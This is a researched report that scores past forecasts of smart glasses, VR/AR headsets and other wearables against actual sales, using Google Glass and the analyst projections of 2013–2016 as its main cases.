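# How well people have predicted the adoption of smart glasses, wristbands and brain interfaces

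## What counts as a forecast, and how to score one

Wearable computers and brain interfaces are devices worn on the face, wrist, ears or scalp, or implanted inside the skull. Since the 1990s, analysts, company founders and futurists have predicted when these devices would become ordinary, and many of the dates they gave have now passed. How accurate were those predictions, and when they missed, by how much and in which direction?

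Smart glasses are glasses with built-in electronics, with or without a display. Display-less AI glasses, such as the main Ray-Ban Meta line, have a camera, microphones, speakers and an AI assistant. A headset, such as the Meta Quest or the Apple Vision Pro, is larger and covers the eyes for virtual or augmented reality. Consumer brain-reading headsets use EEG (electroencephalography), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. An EMG (electromyography) wristband reads the electrical activity of the forearm muscles and turns it into commands. A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns measured brain activity into commands for a machine, and an implanted BCI has electrodes inside the skull or its blood vessels. AI pins and pendants clip to clothing or hang from the neck and connect the wearer to an AI assistant. The report also covers smartwatches, fitness bands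 and wireless earbuds.

Many of these devices now come with AI. AI mediation means that AI comes between a person and what they perceive, look up, write or say, for example by summarising, translating, prompting or filtering. IDC (2025), a market research firm that counts device shipments, gives the example of a wearer who asks the glasses "What's that building in front of me?" Researchers mostly work with a narrower idea, AI-mediated communication, in which AI helps produce or transform the messages people send each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) takes that definition from Hancock and colleagues, and cites work in which AI-suggested replies changed how people wrote and raised their trust in the person they were writing to. AI mediation can also change what people expect of each other. In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026), a language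 model turned sensor data about older adults into summaries for relatives living elsewhere, and one older participant came to expect the relative to check the summary regularly.

A phone can do all of this too, and an owner of AI glasses may never speak to the assistant, so device sales are a poor measure of how widely AI mediation has spread.

### What the number counts

Most market forecasts predict shipments, meaning the units sent to shops or buyers in a given period. Ubrani and Bouchard (2026), who track personal computers for IDC, count shipments to distribution channels as well as to end users, so their totals include units still in a warehouse. Virtual Reality News points out that smart-glasses shipments do not show whether anyone still wears the product after the first week. Shipments can also fall while the number of wearers holds steady, because shops that overstock one year order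 less the next. IDC's *Global Shipments of Wearable Devices Forecast to Rebound in 2023* (2023) blamed excess inventory for depressing shipments.

The possible counts can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical gadget might ship 10 million units a year for five years, with each unit sold to a different buyer and two thirds of the units still in use at the end.

| Quantity | What it counts | Value in year 5 |
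|---|---|---|
| Shipments | Units sent out that year | 10 million |
| Cumulative sales | All units sold since launch | 50 million |
| Active use | People who still use one | About 33 million |
| Share of population | Active users divided by everyone alive | About 0.4% |

A forecast of "50 million by year 5" could mean annual sales or total sales. If 10 million devices sell each year, the forecast is exactly right as a total but five times too high as an annual figure. Comparing a forecast of one quantity with a count of another can create an error this large or hide a real one.

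The two-thirds figure is roughly the share of Apple devices sold that are still active. Asymco's *The Number* (2018) compared 1.3 billion active Apple devices with about 2.05 billion sold since mid-2007 and found a ratio near 64%, which had barely changed over the years. In the two years before that count, Apple sold some 587 million devices, but its active base grew by only 300 million because the rest made up for devices that had dropped out of use. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple says it now has 1 billion total active devices*, Apple had earlier defined an active device as one that had engaged with its services in the last 90 days. The count is of devices, so someone with a phone, a laptop and a watch is counted three times. Asymco's sales total also leaves out the Apple TV, which Apple's active count includes, so 64% is probably a little too high. Most of these devices are phones and computers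 that people rely on every day, and smart glasses may not stay in use at the same rate.

Category boundaries are a less obvious problem in scoring forecasts. For the first quarter of 2026, IDC put Meta's market share at 69.2%, while Counterpoint, a rival research firm, put it at about 84%. Virtual Reality News attributes the gap to the firms defining the category differently. "Extended reality", or XR, is an even more troublesome category because it combines glasses and headsets. Ubrani and Llamas (2026), in *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category*, report that the total rose because glasses sold well, even though headset shipments fell sharply. Someone who had forecast a boom in headsets could cite that total and claim to have been right.

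### Forecast ratio and lateness

Suppose an analyst predicts that a gadget will sell 10 million units a year by its fifth year. It sells 2 million in year 5 and first reaches 10 million in year 9. The forecast ratio is the predicted number divided by the actual number for the same date, here 10 ÷ 2 = 5. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too high. Lateness is the number of years from the predicted date of an event to its actual date, here 9 − 5 = 4. Lateness is negative if the event happens early.

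The two measures describe the same miss, but they can come apart. If sales grow by a constant factor *g* each year, then

lateness = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(*g*).

In the example, sales grew by about 50% a year. If they had doubled every year, a ratio of 5 would have meant a delay of only 2.3 years; at 10% growth, it would have meant 17. A large ratio may therefore reflect a modest timing error in a fast-growing market, but in a stagnant market it means the forecaster was wrong about the product. If sales never reach 10 million, lateness can only be recorded as "at least" some number of years. Leaving such cases out of an average would make forecasters look more accurate than they were, because these are the worst misses.

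Businesses usually measure forecast error as a percentage of the actual figure. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, showed that this favours methods that predict too low. Predicting 10 million when the truth is 2 million is an error of 400%, while predicting 2 million when the truth is 10 million is an error of only 80%, though both are wrong by a factor of five. Tofallis recommends the logarithm of predicted over actual, which gives the two errors the same size, since ln 5 is 1.61 and ln 0.2 is −1.61. These logarithms average to zero, which corresponds to a typical ratio of 1. The plain average of 5 and 0.2 is 2.6, which would wrongly suggest a bias towards optimism. The spread matters as well, because an average ratio of 1 can come from large errors in both directions.

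### Vague wording, scenarios and "could reach"

Many predictions are too vague to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) learned little about how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead had been, partly because of their wording. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked, but a 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991 cannot, since "wide access" might mean thousands of people or billions. Forecasts about wearable computers have the same problem when they use terms like "mainstream" or "replace the smartphone". A scorable forecast specifies the device, the quantity or event, the date, and whether it covers the world or one country.

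Some forecasts come as scenarios. Suppose a bank publishes a low case of 5 million units, a base case of 20 million and a high case of 60 million, and the product sells 8 million. The ratio of forecast to actual sales is about 0.6 for the low case, 2.5 for the base case and 7.5 for the high case. A fair record gives the whole range and notes that the outcome fell inside it, near the bottom, and that the base case was 2.5 times actual sales. The bank deserves only limited credit for including the outcome, because its high case is twelve times its low case and a wide enough range will include any outcome.

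The word "could" also makes a single-number forecast hard to prove wrong. In its 2026 forecast for personal computers, IDC wrote that shipments would fall 11.3% over the year and that late-year declines "could reach 20%". A 5% fall over the year would prove the first forecast wrong, but a 12% late-year fall would not contradict the second.

*People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) reviews experiments in which people saw a range of outcomes and completed a sentence such as "It is possible that the battery will last for … hours". They tended to choose values at the top of the range, which had a probability of 5% to 10%, although people typically take "possible" to mean about 50%. In one study, the same participants called a sea-level rise "possible" when the data gave it a 10% chance, then put its chance at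 50%. The effect depends on the wording. When people could choose their own phrasing, only about 15% of statements named an extreme value.

Forecasters can also get credit easily by saying "could". Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture looking back on his research, describes two imaginary forecasters. One says it is possible that the oil price will reach $20, and the other says it is not quite certain. Two thirds of respondents thought the second had the higher probability in mind. A different group learned that the price did reach $20, and two thirds of them judged the first forecaster more right. A forecast of "could reach 50 million" is therefore best read as the top of a range whose bottom the author left out. Dividing it by the actual figure shows how far off the headline was, but much less about what the analyst expected.

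### Forecasts that carry a probability

A few forecasts state a probability, and these can be graded with the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. Brier devised it at the US Weather Bureau and published it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its usual modern form, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.36. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds the squared differences for every possible outcome, so its scores for yes-or-no questions are twice as large and range from 0 to 2.

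The score's main virtue is that it rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. Brier wrote that a forecaster who states only certainties without the skill to back them "is fooling nobody but himself". If a forecaster believes the chance is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Stating zero gives 0.30 and stating 90% gives 0.57, both of which are worse.

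Brier's version can also score scenarios if the author gives each one a probability. Suppose the bank had given 20% to sales under 10 million, 50% to sales between 10 and 40 million, and 30% to anything higher. Sales of 8 million fall in the lowest band, so the score is 0.8² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.98. A forecaster with no information, who gave each band a one-third probability, would have scored 0.67, which is better than the bank's score.

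A score means little without a comparison of that kind. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and repeating "30%" every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster showed skill. For new gadgets, the equivalent comparison is a base rate, meaning how often or how fast something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. People can reasonably disagree about which cases belong in that class. The Brier score of a single forecast is also weak evidence of skill, because events with a 90% chance should fail to happen one time in ten.

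### Who forecasts, and what a high number is worth to them

Market research firms produce most of the unit forecasts and make their living by selling them. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, studied Gartner, the largest analyst firm in information technology, as a seller of knowledge about the future. They expect firms to be more accountable for short-term assessments, which clients can check, than for long-range predictions, which may lie too far off for anyone to answer for. IPVM's *Inside Look Into Scam Market Research* (2019) relays an anonymous insider's account of disreputable firms that make groundless optimistic projections to sell reports for thousands of dollars each. This is only one person's account, and it would be unfair to extend the accusation to firms that actually track shipments. IDC, for example, has forecast a shrinking PC market, which shows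 that such firms do publish bad news, at least about mature products.

Forecasts can be too high without bad faith. Influencer Relations' *IT market forecasting is dangerously broken* describes analyst firms predicting growth of around 7% in IT services when none of ten groups of suppliers was growing faster than 5%. The article attributes this mainly to forecasters asking buyers what they expect to spend, which buyers predict unreliably.

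Founders gain more directly, because forecasting a large market helps them raise money and recruit staff. Pollock and Williams cite earlier research which found that innovators set initial promises high to attract sponsors. Sincere founders may not forecast much better. *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) found that over 6,000 firms predicted even their own sales poorly when paid for accuracy. Bank analysts work for institutions that may trade a company's shares or help it issue them, and forecasts of a large market support a high share price. Futurists sell books and talks, which are easier to sell when the predicted date falls within the audience's lifetime.

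Funk (2019), in *What's Behind Technological Hype*, adds consultants, universities and news sites seeking page views to the list of those who profit from hype. His example is a 2001 forecast by the US National Science Foundation that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015, which helped to justify more than $20 billion of government support. Funk compares this forecast with a market of under $5 billion for graphene and carbon nanotubes. The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot yield a forecast ratio because the forecast covered the whole field and the market figure covers only two materials.

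Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus ask people for probabilities and score them once the answer is known, so participants gain nothing by forecasting high. Some forecasters have an incentive to forecast low, such as a listed company that would rather give investors a sales figure for next quarter that it can beat.

Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Pollock and Williams discuss Moore's law, the prediction that chips would keep growing in complexity at a steady rate, which came true partly because the industry believed it and invested accordingly. An optimistic forecast for smart glasses may attract the money to build them, so a ratio near 1 may reflect the forecast's influence as well as foresight.

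### Which forecasts get remembered

Collections of old predictions make forecasters look more foolish than they were, partly because reporters pick up the bold ones. If ten analysts' estimates scatter evenly around the truth, and newspapers print only the highest, which is three times the actual figure, the surviving record has a forecast-to-actual ratio of 3 even though the group as a whole was unbiased. Juanchich and colleagues found that their participants judged the most likely outcomes more useful but extreme predictions more interesting, which would encourage this kind of selection.

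The second bias comes from hindsight. People go back to predictions about products that flopped, and among worn computers the obvious candidate is Google Glass, for which analysts made sales forecasts in 2013. They rarely go back to a cautious forecast for a product that then sold far better. Muehlhauser noticed that in the argument about long-range forecasting, believers pick predictions that look prescient and sceptics pick ones that were badly wrong. Including devices that succeeded as well as those that failed, and following one forecaster's successive predictions for the same device, partly corrects the bias. Neither step recovers the dull forecasts that nobody reported, so an average forecast ratio taken from published predictions probably overstates how optimistic forecasters are as a group.

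## Google Glass and the sales forecasts of 2013

Google Glass was a small computer mounted on the side of a spectacle frame, with a camera and a screen about the size of a postage stamp. The wearer controlled it by voice or with a touchpad on the rim, and it usually connected to the internet through a phone. Google called its first buyers Explorers. According to FutureFive New Zealand (2015), they could buy it in the United States for $1,500 from 15 April 2013, and Google began selling it to the American public at the same price on 15 May 2014.

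The Explorer edition of Glass was still a test version. Fortune's *Google shatters the Glass ceiling* (2014) expected a consumer model later that year, but none came. In January 2015 Google announced that it would end Explorer sales on the 19th, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google to end explorer program for Glass, realign wearable business* (2015). DW's *Google to stop consumer sales of Glass* (2015) said that Google hoped to bring Glass back as a cheaper consumer product. Glass returned in 2017 as a tool for businesses instead, according to Road to VR's *Google Discontinues Glass Enterprise Edition Smartglasses*. Google stopped selling the business version on 15 March 2023 and stopped supporting it on 15 September, according to its *Glass Enterprise Edition Announcement FAQ* (2023).

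### What analysts predicted

The market research firm IHS published its forecast on 24 April 2013, the month when developers began to receive Glass. BGR's *More than 9 million Google Glass-like devices expected to ship by 2016* (2013) reprints the press release, which covers smart glasses from all makers. In the upside case, worldwide shipments would rise from 50,000 in 2012 to 124,000 in 2013 and 6.6 million in 2016, for a five-year total of 9.4 million. MediaPost's *10 Million Smart Glasses To Ship In Next 4 Years* (2013) gives the forecasts for the years between, 434,000 in 2014 and 2.17 million in 2015.

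IHS also published a pessimistic case of about 1 million glasses in total through 2016, which would happen if developers failed to write compelling applications and people used the glasses mainly as wearable cameras. MediaPost linked the same low number to privacy legislation. Theo Ahadome, a senior analyst at IHS, said that "the upside scenario seems more likely".

In a release of 12 November 2013, reprinted in BGR's *Smart glasses shipments seen hitting 10 million by 2018* (2013), Juniper Research forecast that shipments "will reach 10 million per annum by 2018", up from an estimated 87,000 in 2013. It gave no range. It expected consumers to lead, followed by businesses and hospitals, as prices fell towards the end of the period. The forecast required shipments to multiply by about 2.6 every year for five years.

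BI Intelligence, the research arm of the news site Business Insider, forecast sales of Glass alone. Before the expected launch, it predicted in Business Insider's *Google Glass Will Become A Mainstream Product And Sell Millions By 2016* that sales would reach 21 million a year by the end of 2018, worth $10.5 billion a year at $500 each. It called this the most likely of the full report's high, middle and low estimates. BI Intelligence assumed that the public launch would come in early to mid-2014 and that Google would cut the price to around $600 within two years.

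ABI Research, another market research firm, made a forecast about as bold, given how near the date was. Its January release, *Ninety Million Wearable Computing Devices Will Be Shipped in 2014* (2014), predicted that makers would ship more than two million smart glasses that year. Oddly, the same release predicted that Glass would not be a significant commercial success in 2014.

The most extreme forecast came from AugmentedReality.Org, an industry group, which predicted that the market would "soar towards 1 billion shipments near the end of the decade" (*Smart Glasses Report Predicts 1 Billion Shipments By 2020*, 2014). Google had already postponed the consumer launch of Glass when this forecast appeared.

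### How far off they were

Google published no sales total for Glass. Ubergizmo (2014) repeated an unsourced figure of about 10,000 units held by Explorers before a one-day public sale in April 2014. That November, Reuters' *Google Glass future clouded as some early believers lose faith* (2014) reported that tens of thousands of people were using Glass in the consumer pilot. Consumer sales over the product's whole life were therefore probably below 100,000.

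There are also few counts of the whole market. In June 2016, IDC estimated smart eyewear shipments at 0.1 million for 2015 and expected 0.2 million for 2016. By that December, its figure for 2016 was about 0.1 million augmented-reality headsets (IDC, *Augmented and virtual reality headsets expected to grow*, 2016). Gartner (2016) counted 0.14 million head-mounted displays of all kinds in 2015. The best count for later years comes from Kagan, a research group within S&P Global. Akins (2021) reports Kagan's estimate of 713,000 smart glasses from all makers in 2019, up 15% from 2018, which implies about 620,000 that year.

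| Forecast | Period | Predicted | Counted | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHS, upside case | 2015 | 2.17 million | 0.10–0.14 million | 16–22 |
| IHS, upside case | 2016 | 6.6 million | 0.1–0.2 million | 33–66 |
| IHS, pessimistic case | 2012–2016, total | About 1 million | About 0.4–0.6 million | About 2 |
| ABI Research | 2014 | Over 2 million | Probably 0.1 million or less | At least 20 |
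| Juniper | 2018 | 10 million | 0.62 million | 16 |
| BI Intelligence (Glass only) | 2018 | 21 million | Under 0.62 million | At least 34 |

The total for 2012 to 2016 is a rough sum. IHS's estimate for 2012, the two firms' estimates for 2013 and the IDC and Gartner figures for 2015 and 2016 add up to between 340,000 and 510,000. Shipments in 2014 were probably no higher than in 2015, so they add 100,000 at most. Even the pessimistic case was therefore too high, but only by a factor of about two, which is much smaller than the other errors. IHS included this case in its press release but recommended a higher forecast.

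IHS's forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked. Its forecast of 124,000 for 2013 was 1.4 times Juniper's estimate for that year. The ratio rose to about 20 for 2015 and at least 33 for 2016, though the last figure is imprecise because IDC rounds to the nearest 100,000. Errors grow this way when a forecaster starts from a sound base but assumes much too fast a growth rate.

Juniper's score of 16 is lenient, since other counts are much lower. ABI counted only 225,000 smart glasses in 2017, according to Statista's *Smart glasses unit shipments worldwide in 2017 and 2022* (2018), and ARtillery Intelligence (2021), which follows the augmented-reality market, put sales of augmented-reality headsets at 250,000 in 2020. The firms presumably define the category differently. Measured against a count of about 250,000, Juniper's forecast was about 40 times too high. BI Intelligence's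 score of 34 is a minimum, since the 620,000 includes every other maker's glasses and Google was selling Glass only to businesses by then.

How late the forecasts were is harder to say. By Kagan's count, fewer smart glasses shipped worldwide in 2019 than IHS had expected for 2015, so that forecast was more than four years late. If shipments had kept growing at 2019's rate of 15%, they would have reached Juniper's 10 million around 2038, about twenty years late. That extrapolation has since proved too pessimistic because of the AI glasses of the 2020s, a different kind of product that nobody could have predicted from the sales of Glass.

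### Launch, price and looks

Between them, IHS, Juniper and BI Intelligence identified price, weak applications, appearance and privacy as obstacles, all of which commentators later blamed for the failure of Glass. The forecasters wrongly assumed that these obstacles would be overcome on schedule. BI Intelligence, for example, wrote that Google would "gradually sort out the barriers to social acceptance".

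The most direct explanation for the errors is that the forecasts assumed a launch that never happened. IHS expected growth to accelerate in 2014 with "the initial public availability of Google Glass", and BI Intelligence assumed a debut by the middle of that year. Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who led the project, had also predicted a 2014 launch, according to Reuters. The missing launch explains nearly all of BI Intelligence's error, because its forecast covered only Glass.

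The lack of a consumer version of Glass explains much less of the error in forecasts of the whole market. Other firms launched more than ten models of smart glasses in 2014, by AugmentedReality.Org's count, but sales the following year were only about 100,000 units. Analysts also kept overestimating sales after Google had withdrawn Glass. *12 Million Augmented Reality Glasses Will Ship by 2020, Says Tractica* (Rosenbaum, 2015) reports that in June 2015 the research firm Tractica forecast 5.4 million a year by 2020. A year later IDC forecast 18.8 million for 2020. Neither firm was expecting a consumer version of Glass. ARtillery's count of 250,000 augmented-reality headsets would make these forecasts about 22 and 75 times too high. Tractica's category seems to have included some virtual-reality headsets, however, so 22 overstates its error.

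Price mattered most in BI Intelligence's model, and $1,500 was a lot for a phone accessory. Fortune's *Cost to make Google Glass* (2014) reports an IHS teardown that estimated the cost of making one at $152.47, with most of the price going to engineering, software and tooling. Google could presumably have sold a cheaper version had it expected to sell many. However, Engadget's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin admits to 'mistakes' over Google Glass* quotes Brin as later saying that he had known too little about supply chains to reach a reasonable price. Reuters found that by November 2014 Glass was selling on eBay for as little as half the list price, not far above the $600 that BI Intelligence had in mind, and early users were still losing interest. Sales of a second-hand prototype with an uncertain future are weak evidence of demand for a finished $600 product, but they don't suggest that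 price alone was holding back millions of buyers.

There is better evidence that appearance mattered. In a survey of 1,000 American adults by BiTE Interactive, an app developer, 45% said that they would not wear Glass because of its looks or because they expected it to be irritating. One in ten said that they would wear it, according to TweakTown's *only 1 out of 10 Americans would wear Google Glass*. A tenth of American adults is more than 20 million people, several hundred times the number who ever used Glass, though the result was reported as bad news for Google. People's answers about a gadget they have never worn are a weak guide to sales, and what owners did is better evidence. One consultant who had bought Glass told Reuters that it looked "super nerdy" and was now gathering dust in a drawer.

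Glasses also have a problem that watches don't. ABI pointed out in 2015 that many people do not normally need glasses, and that those who do need specific lenses. Google had arranged prescription versions with an American vision insurer early in 2014, which helped people who already wore glasses but gave others no new reason to wear them.

### The objections to the camera

Some people objected to Glass before anyone could buy it. In March 2013 the 5 Point, a bar in Seattle, announced a ban. Its owner, Dave Meinert, said the ban was partly a joke for Facebook and partly serious, because the bar did not let people film other customers without their consent (Washington Times, 2013). Caesars Entertainment said it would not allow Glass at its gambling tables or shows in Las Vegas, where its casinos already prohibited computers and recording devices (Skift, 2013). By February 2014 some restaurants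 and pubs had thrown wearers out. Google responded with a code of conduct that advised Explorers not to be "creepy or rude (aka, a 'Glasshole')" (AFP, *Google asks Internet eyewear fans not to be "Glassholes"*, 2014).

Polls that seem to show the camera doomed Glass are hard to interpret. The survey company Toluna found that privacy and safety worries would keep 72% of Americans from wearing it (Price, 2014, *Study: 72% of Americans Won't Wear Google Glass Because of Privacy Worries*). A few weeks earlier, Toluna had found that 71% of Australians had privacy concerns and 41% would still consider buying Glass at the full price of 1,670 Australian dollars (B&T, 2014, *Google Glass*). Evidently, at least some people who worried about privacy would also consider buying it.

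A Pew Research Center poll, summarised by the privacy group EPIC in *Pew Survey Finds Opposition to Drones, Robots, and Google Glass* (2014), is also often cited. It found that 53% of Americans thought it would be a change for the worse if most people wore "implants or other devices that constantly show them information". The question did not mention cameras, so the poll did not measure unease about them.

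The actual danger to bystanders was modest. *Securing Bystander Privacy in Mixed Reality While Protecting the User Experience* (2023), a case study of Glass and later devices, notes that the camera had limited resolution, that a visible light came on during video capture, and that Glass had no depth sensors and little processing power. It concludes that public perception held the product back even though the technical vulnerability was absent. A phone could film a stranger just as well, but a bystander could see when someone raised a phone, while Glass pointed at people all the time.

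The Ray-Ban Meta line, which has a camera, had sold more than 2 million units by mid-2025, according to AR Insider's *New Study Projects Headworn AR Revenue to Reach 13 Billion by 2029* (2025), and Ubrani and Llamas credit smart glasses with most of the growth in extended reality that year. Objections to the camera were therefore not enough on their own to make such glasses fail. They may still have been enough to make Glass fail, because it was so conspicuous that a whole room could see its wearer might be recording. Ordinary-looking frames draw fewer objections partly because fewer bystanders notice them, so their success does not prove that people now approve of the cameras.

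Reactions can also soften with exposure. One study of 16 wearers and 22 non-users, summarised in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), recorded curiosity, discomfort, indifference and habituation. The study was small and did not concern Glass, but few of the people who objected in 2013 had met more than one or two wearers, so they had little chance to get used to the device.

### A device without a daily use

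The explanation that fits the most evidence is that Glass did little for an ordinary person that a phone did not already do. IHS had made this point in its 2013 release, where Ahadome noted that the usefulness of Glass was "not readily apparent", so everything would depend on the applications.

The applications did not arrive in time. Of 16 Glass developers whom Reuters contacted in November 2014, nine had stopped or abandoned their projects, mostly because of a lack of customers or the device's limitations, and three more had switched to business software. Twitter had withdrawn its app. Poor sales partly explain these departures, and one developer told Reuters that he would see things differently if Google had sold 200 million units. Two developers who stayed served people whose hands or eyes were busy. Strava, whose app gives cyclists and runners live data, found Glass well suited to its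 users, and another developer was using it to detect drivers who were falling asleep.

Factories and hospitals had many such people. At AGCO, a maker of farm machinery, workers logged quality checks up to 20% faster with Glass, according to an article reproduced in Ogilvy's *Future of Work, Think Series*. CrowdOptic, a company that streamed video from Glass for surgeons, had its system in 19 American hospitals in November 2014, and its chief executive expected 100 early in 2015. The Los Angeles Times reported in mid-January that 50 hospitals were using the software, so the forecast was about twice the outcome even in a field where Glass worked.

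The emphasis of Brin's account has shifted a little. In 2025 he told Google's developer conference that a "technology gap" had since closed, because AI lets glasses help without constantly distracting the wearer. Later that year, in a talk that appears in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he blamed himself for commercialising Glass before it was cheap and polished enough, and said that outside expectations and expenses then rise until a team has to deliver by a certain date. Optimistic forecasts add to that pressure. Google was preparing to sell smart glasses again when he gave both accounts, so the suggestion that the idea was sound and only the timing was wrong deserves some caution.

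### The turn to business

ABI Research quickly changed its view. On 27 January 2015, days after Google withdrew Glass from consumers, it released *Smart Glasses Set for Significant Enterprise, Not Consumer, Adoption in 2015* (2015), which forecast that businesses and the public sector would account for more than 90% of that year's smart glasses. ABI called the case for general-purpose consumer glasses weak, citing their projectors, battery life and "very obtrusive" form. It thought smartwatches and wireless earbuds were better options for consumers.

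ABI was right about who would buy smart glasses. Kagan's analyst said in 2021 that most demand had come from businesses, and according to AR Insider, businesses still accounted for 71% of worldwide revenue from augmented-reality and AI glasses in 2024.

Analysts then looked to business buyers for the growth they had once expected from consumers. IDC based its forecast of 18.8 million for 2020 on use by workers in the field and on factory floors. In March 2018 ABI forecast that shipments would rise from 225,000 in 2017 to 32.7 million in 2022. That 145-fold increase was steeper than the 115-fold five-year increase Juniper had forecast in 2013.

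ABI's 2018 forecast was probably at least ten times too high. Kiplinger's *Business Is Driving the Smart Glasses Boom* cites ABI's later estimate that businesses received fewer than 2 million smart glasses in 2022. Consumers cannot have made up the difference, because the leading consumer line took until 2025 to pass 2 million in total. ABI's new forecast, again for five years ahead, was 25 million business shipments in 2027.

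ABI Research's *5G, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi key to Value Proposition for Industrial Smart Glasses* also forecast that manufacturers alone would have 25 million connected smart glasses in use by 2026. That looks far too high. IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* reports that shipments of augmented-reality devices grew 14.1% "from a small base" in the second quarter of 2026.

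One long-range business forecast did better, at least on spending. In April 2016 the research firm Forrester published *How Enterprise Smart Glasses Will Drive Workforce Enablement*, with projections for the United States through 2025. According to press accounts, Forrester projected that 14.4 million American workers would use smart glasses in 2025, up from 400,000 in 2016, and that spending would reach $3.6 billion, up from $6 million.

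The starting figures are strange, because six million dollars would have bought only 4,000 units at the price of Glass, while 400,000 workers is twice the number of smart glasses that IDC expected to ship worldwide that year. The spending forecast for 2025 is closer to reality. AR Insider's article gives worldwide revenue of $2.61 billion for 2024, about $1.9 billion of it from businesses. Forrester's figure for American companies was therefore roughly double what businesses worldwide had spent a year earlier, and it exceeded American spending by a larger factor, since the United States is only part of the world market. Even so, an error of a few times in a nine-year forecast is far smaller than the errors of Juniper, BI Intelligence and IHS's upside case over three to five years.

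## Virtual and augmented reality headsets

While Glass was failing, analysts were making even larger forecasts for virtual-reality (VR) and augmented-reality (AR) headsets, which are bulkier. A VR headset replaces the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene, so people mostly use it indoors, often to play games. An AR headset lets the wearer see the room and adds images to it. Both weigh far more than ordinary glasses, which weigh 15 to 40 grams. Ball (2023), a technology investor and writer, puts the tolerable weight of a VR headset at 300 to 700 grams in the essay *Why VR/AR Gets Farther Away as It Comes Into Focus*.

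Forecasters in 2015 and 2016 treated headsets and glasses as one future market because they expected that people would be able to wear AR headsets anywhere. *Augmented and virtual reality to hit $150 billion, disrupting mobile by 2020* (Merel, 2015) compared VR to wearing a games console on the face and AR to wearing "a transparent mobile phone". The investment bank Goldman Sachs made a single forecast covering Google Glass, Microsoft's AR headset, HoloLens, and Facebook's VR headset, Oculus.

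### The forecasts for 2020

Tim Merel, who ran the advisory and research firm Digi-Capital, wrote that revenue "could hit" $150 billion by 2020, with $120 billion from AR and $30 billion from VR. There was little sales history to work from, so he reasoned from existing markets. He expected VR to reach tens of millions of users, mainly gamers, at console prices, and AR to reach hundreds of millions at smartphone prices and take a share of what people spend through their phones. Later that month Fortune ran Gaudiosi (2015), *How augmented reality and virtual reality will generate $150 billion in revenue*, whose title has "will" where Merel had written "could".

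In January 2016 Digi-Capital cut its forecast of total AR and VR revenue in 2020 to $120 billion, according to Advanced Television's *VR revenue could be $120bn by 2020* (2016). It moved its AR revenue forecast back by 12 months because it now expected consumer AR to launch around 2017 instead of 2016, and it left its VR forecast almost unchanged. That August, IDC's *Worldwide Revenues for Augmented and Virtual Reality Forecast to Reach $162B* (2016) predicted that revenue would grow from $5.2 billion in 2016 to more than $162 billion in 2020.

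IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Augmented and Virtual Reality Forecast to Deliver Strong Growth* (2020) estimated that spending in 2020 was just over $12 billion, so the three forecasts were too high by a factor of 10 to 13.5. The comparison is most reliable for IDC, because the forecast and the outcome both come from its own spending guide. Digi-Capital may have defined the market more widely, but its forecast of $30 billion for VR alone was two and a half times the combined spending on VR and AR worldwide.

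IDC's 2020 release also forecast $72.8 billion for 2024. Gartner's *Emerging Tech* (2024) put that year's market at $11.5 billion, counting headsets and business software but not consumer games. IDC's figure is about 6 times as large, but the comparison is rough because the two differ in scope. Gartner did not expect headsets to reach mainstream buyers before 2030, yet it projected $370 billion by 2034, a 32-fold increase in ten years.

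### Goldman Sachs's three cases for 2025

In January 2016, Goldman Sachs forecast that virtual and augmented reality would generate $80 billion in revenue in 2025, with $45 billion from hardware and $35 billion from software. Its estimates ranged from $23 billion if adoption was slower to $182 billion if it was faster. The base case assumed that makers would ship 125 million headsets a year, which implies an average price of $360. The bank expected video games to be the largest use, with 216 million users, but also expected revenue from fields such as healthcare, engineering and real estate. It considered its unit forecasts cautious, noting that they assumed "far slower adoption than smartphones or tablets", two of the fastest-growing devices ever sold.

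The best unit count comes from IDC. In *Global XR Shipments Rebound Behind Glasses-First Momentum*, Llamas and Ubrani (2025) expected shipments of headsets and smart glasses to grow 41.6% in 2025 to 14.5 million, with VR and mixed-reality headsets falling 42.8% and everything else growing 211.2%. Those growth rates imply about 3.9 million headsets. Goldman's base case was about 32 times that number, and almost nine times the 14.5 million total, which includes smart glasses without a display.

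The slow case was the most accurate of the three, but it was still too high. Its $23 billion forecast is twice Gartner's figure for 2024, the nearest available year. Its $15 billion hardware component looks even less accurate. According to IDC (2024), the average headset price passed $1,000 in early 2024, when Apple entered the market. Even at $1,000 each, 3.9 million headsets would bring in only $3.9 billion.

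Goldman Sachs' charts give no probabilities for the cases, so a reader could not tell whether the bank thought slow uptake had a 10% or a 40% chance. Its public summary, *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2016), gave only the $80 billion figure. The outcome appears to have fallen below even the low case, although the high case was eight times as large.

### IDC's forecasts of headset shipments

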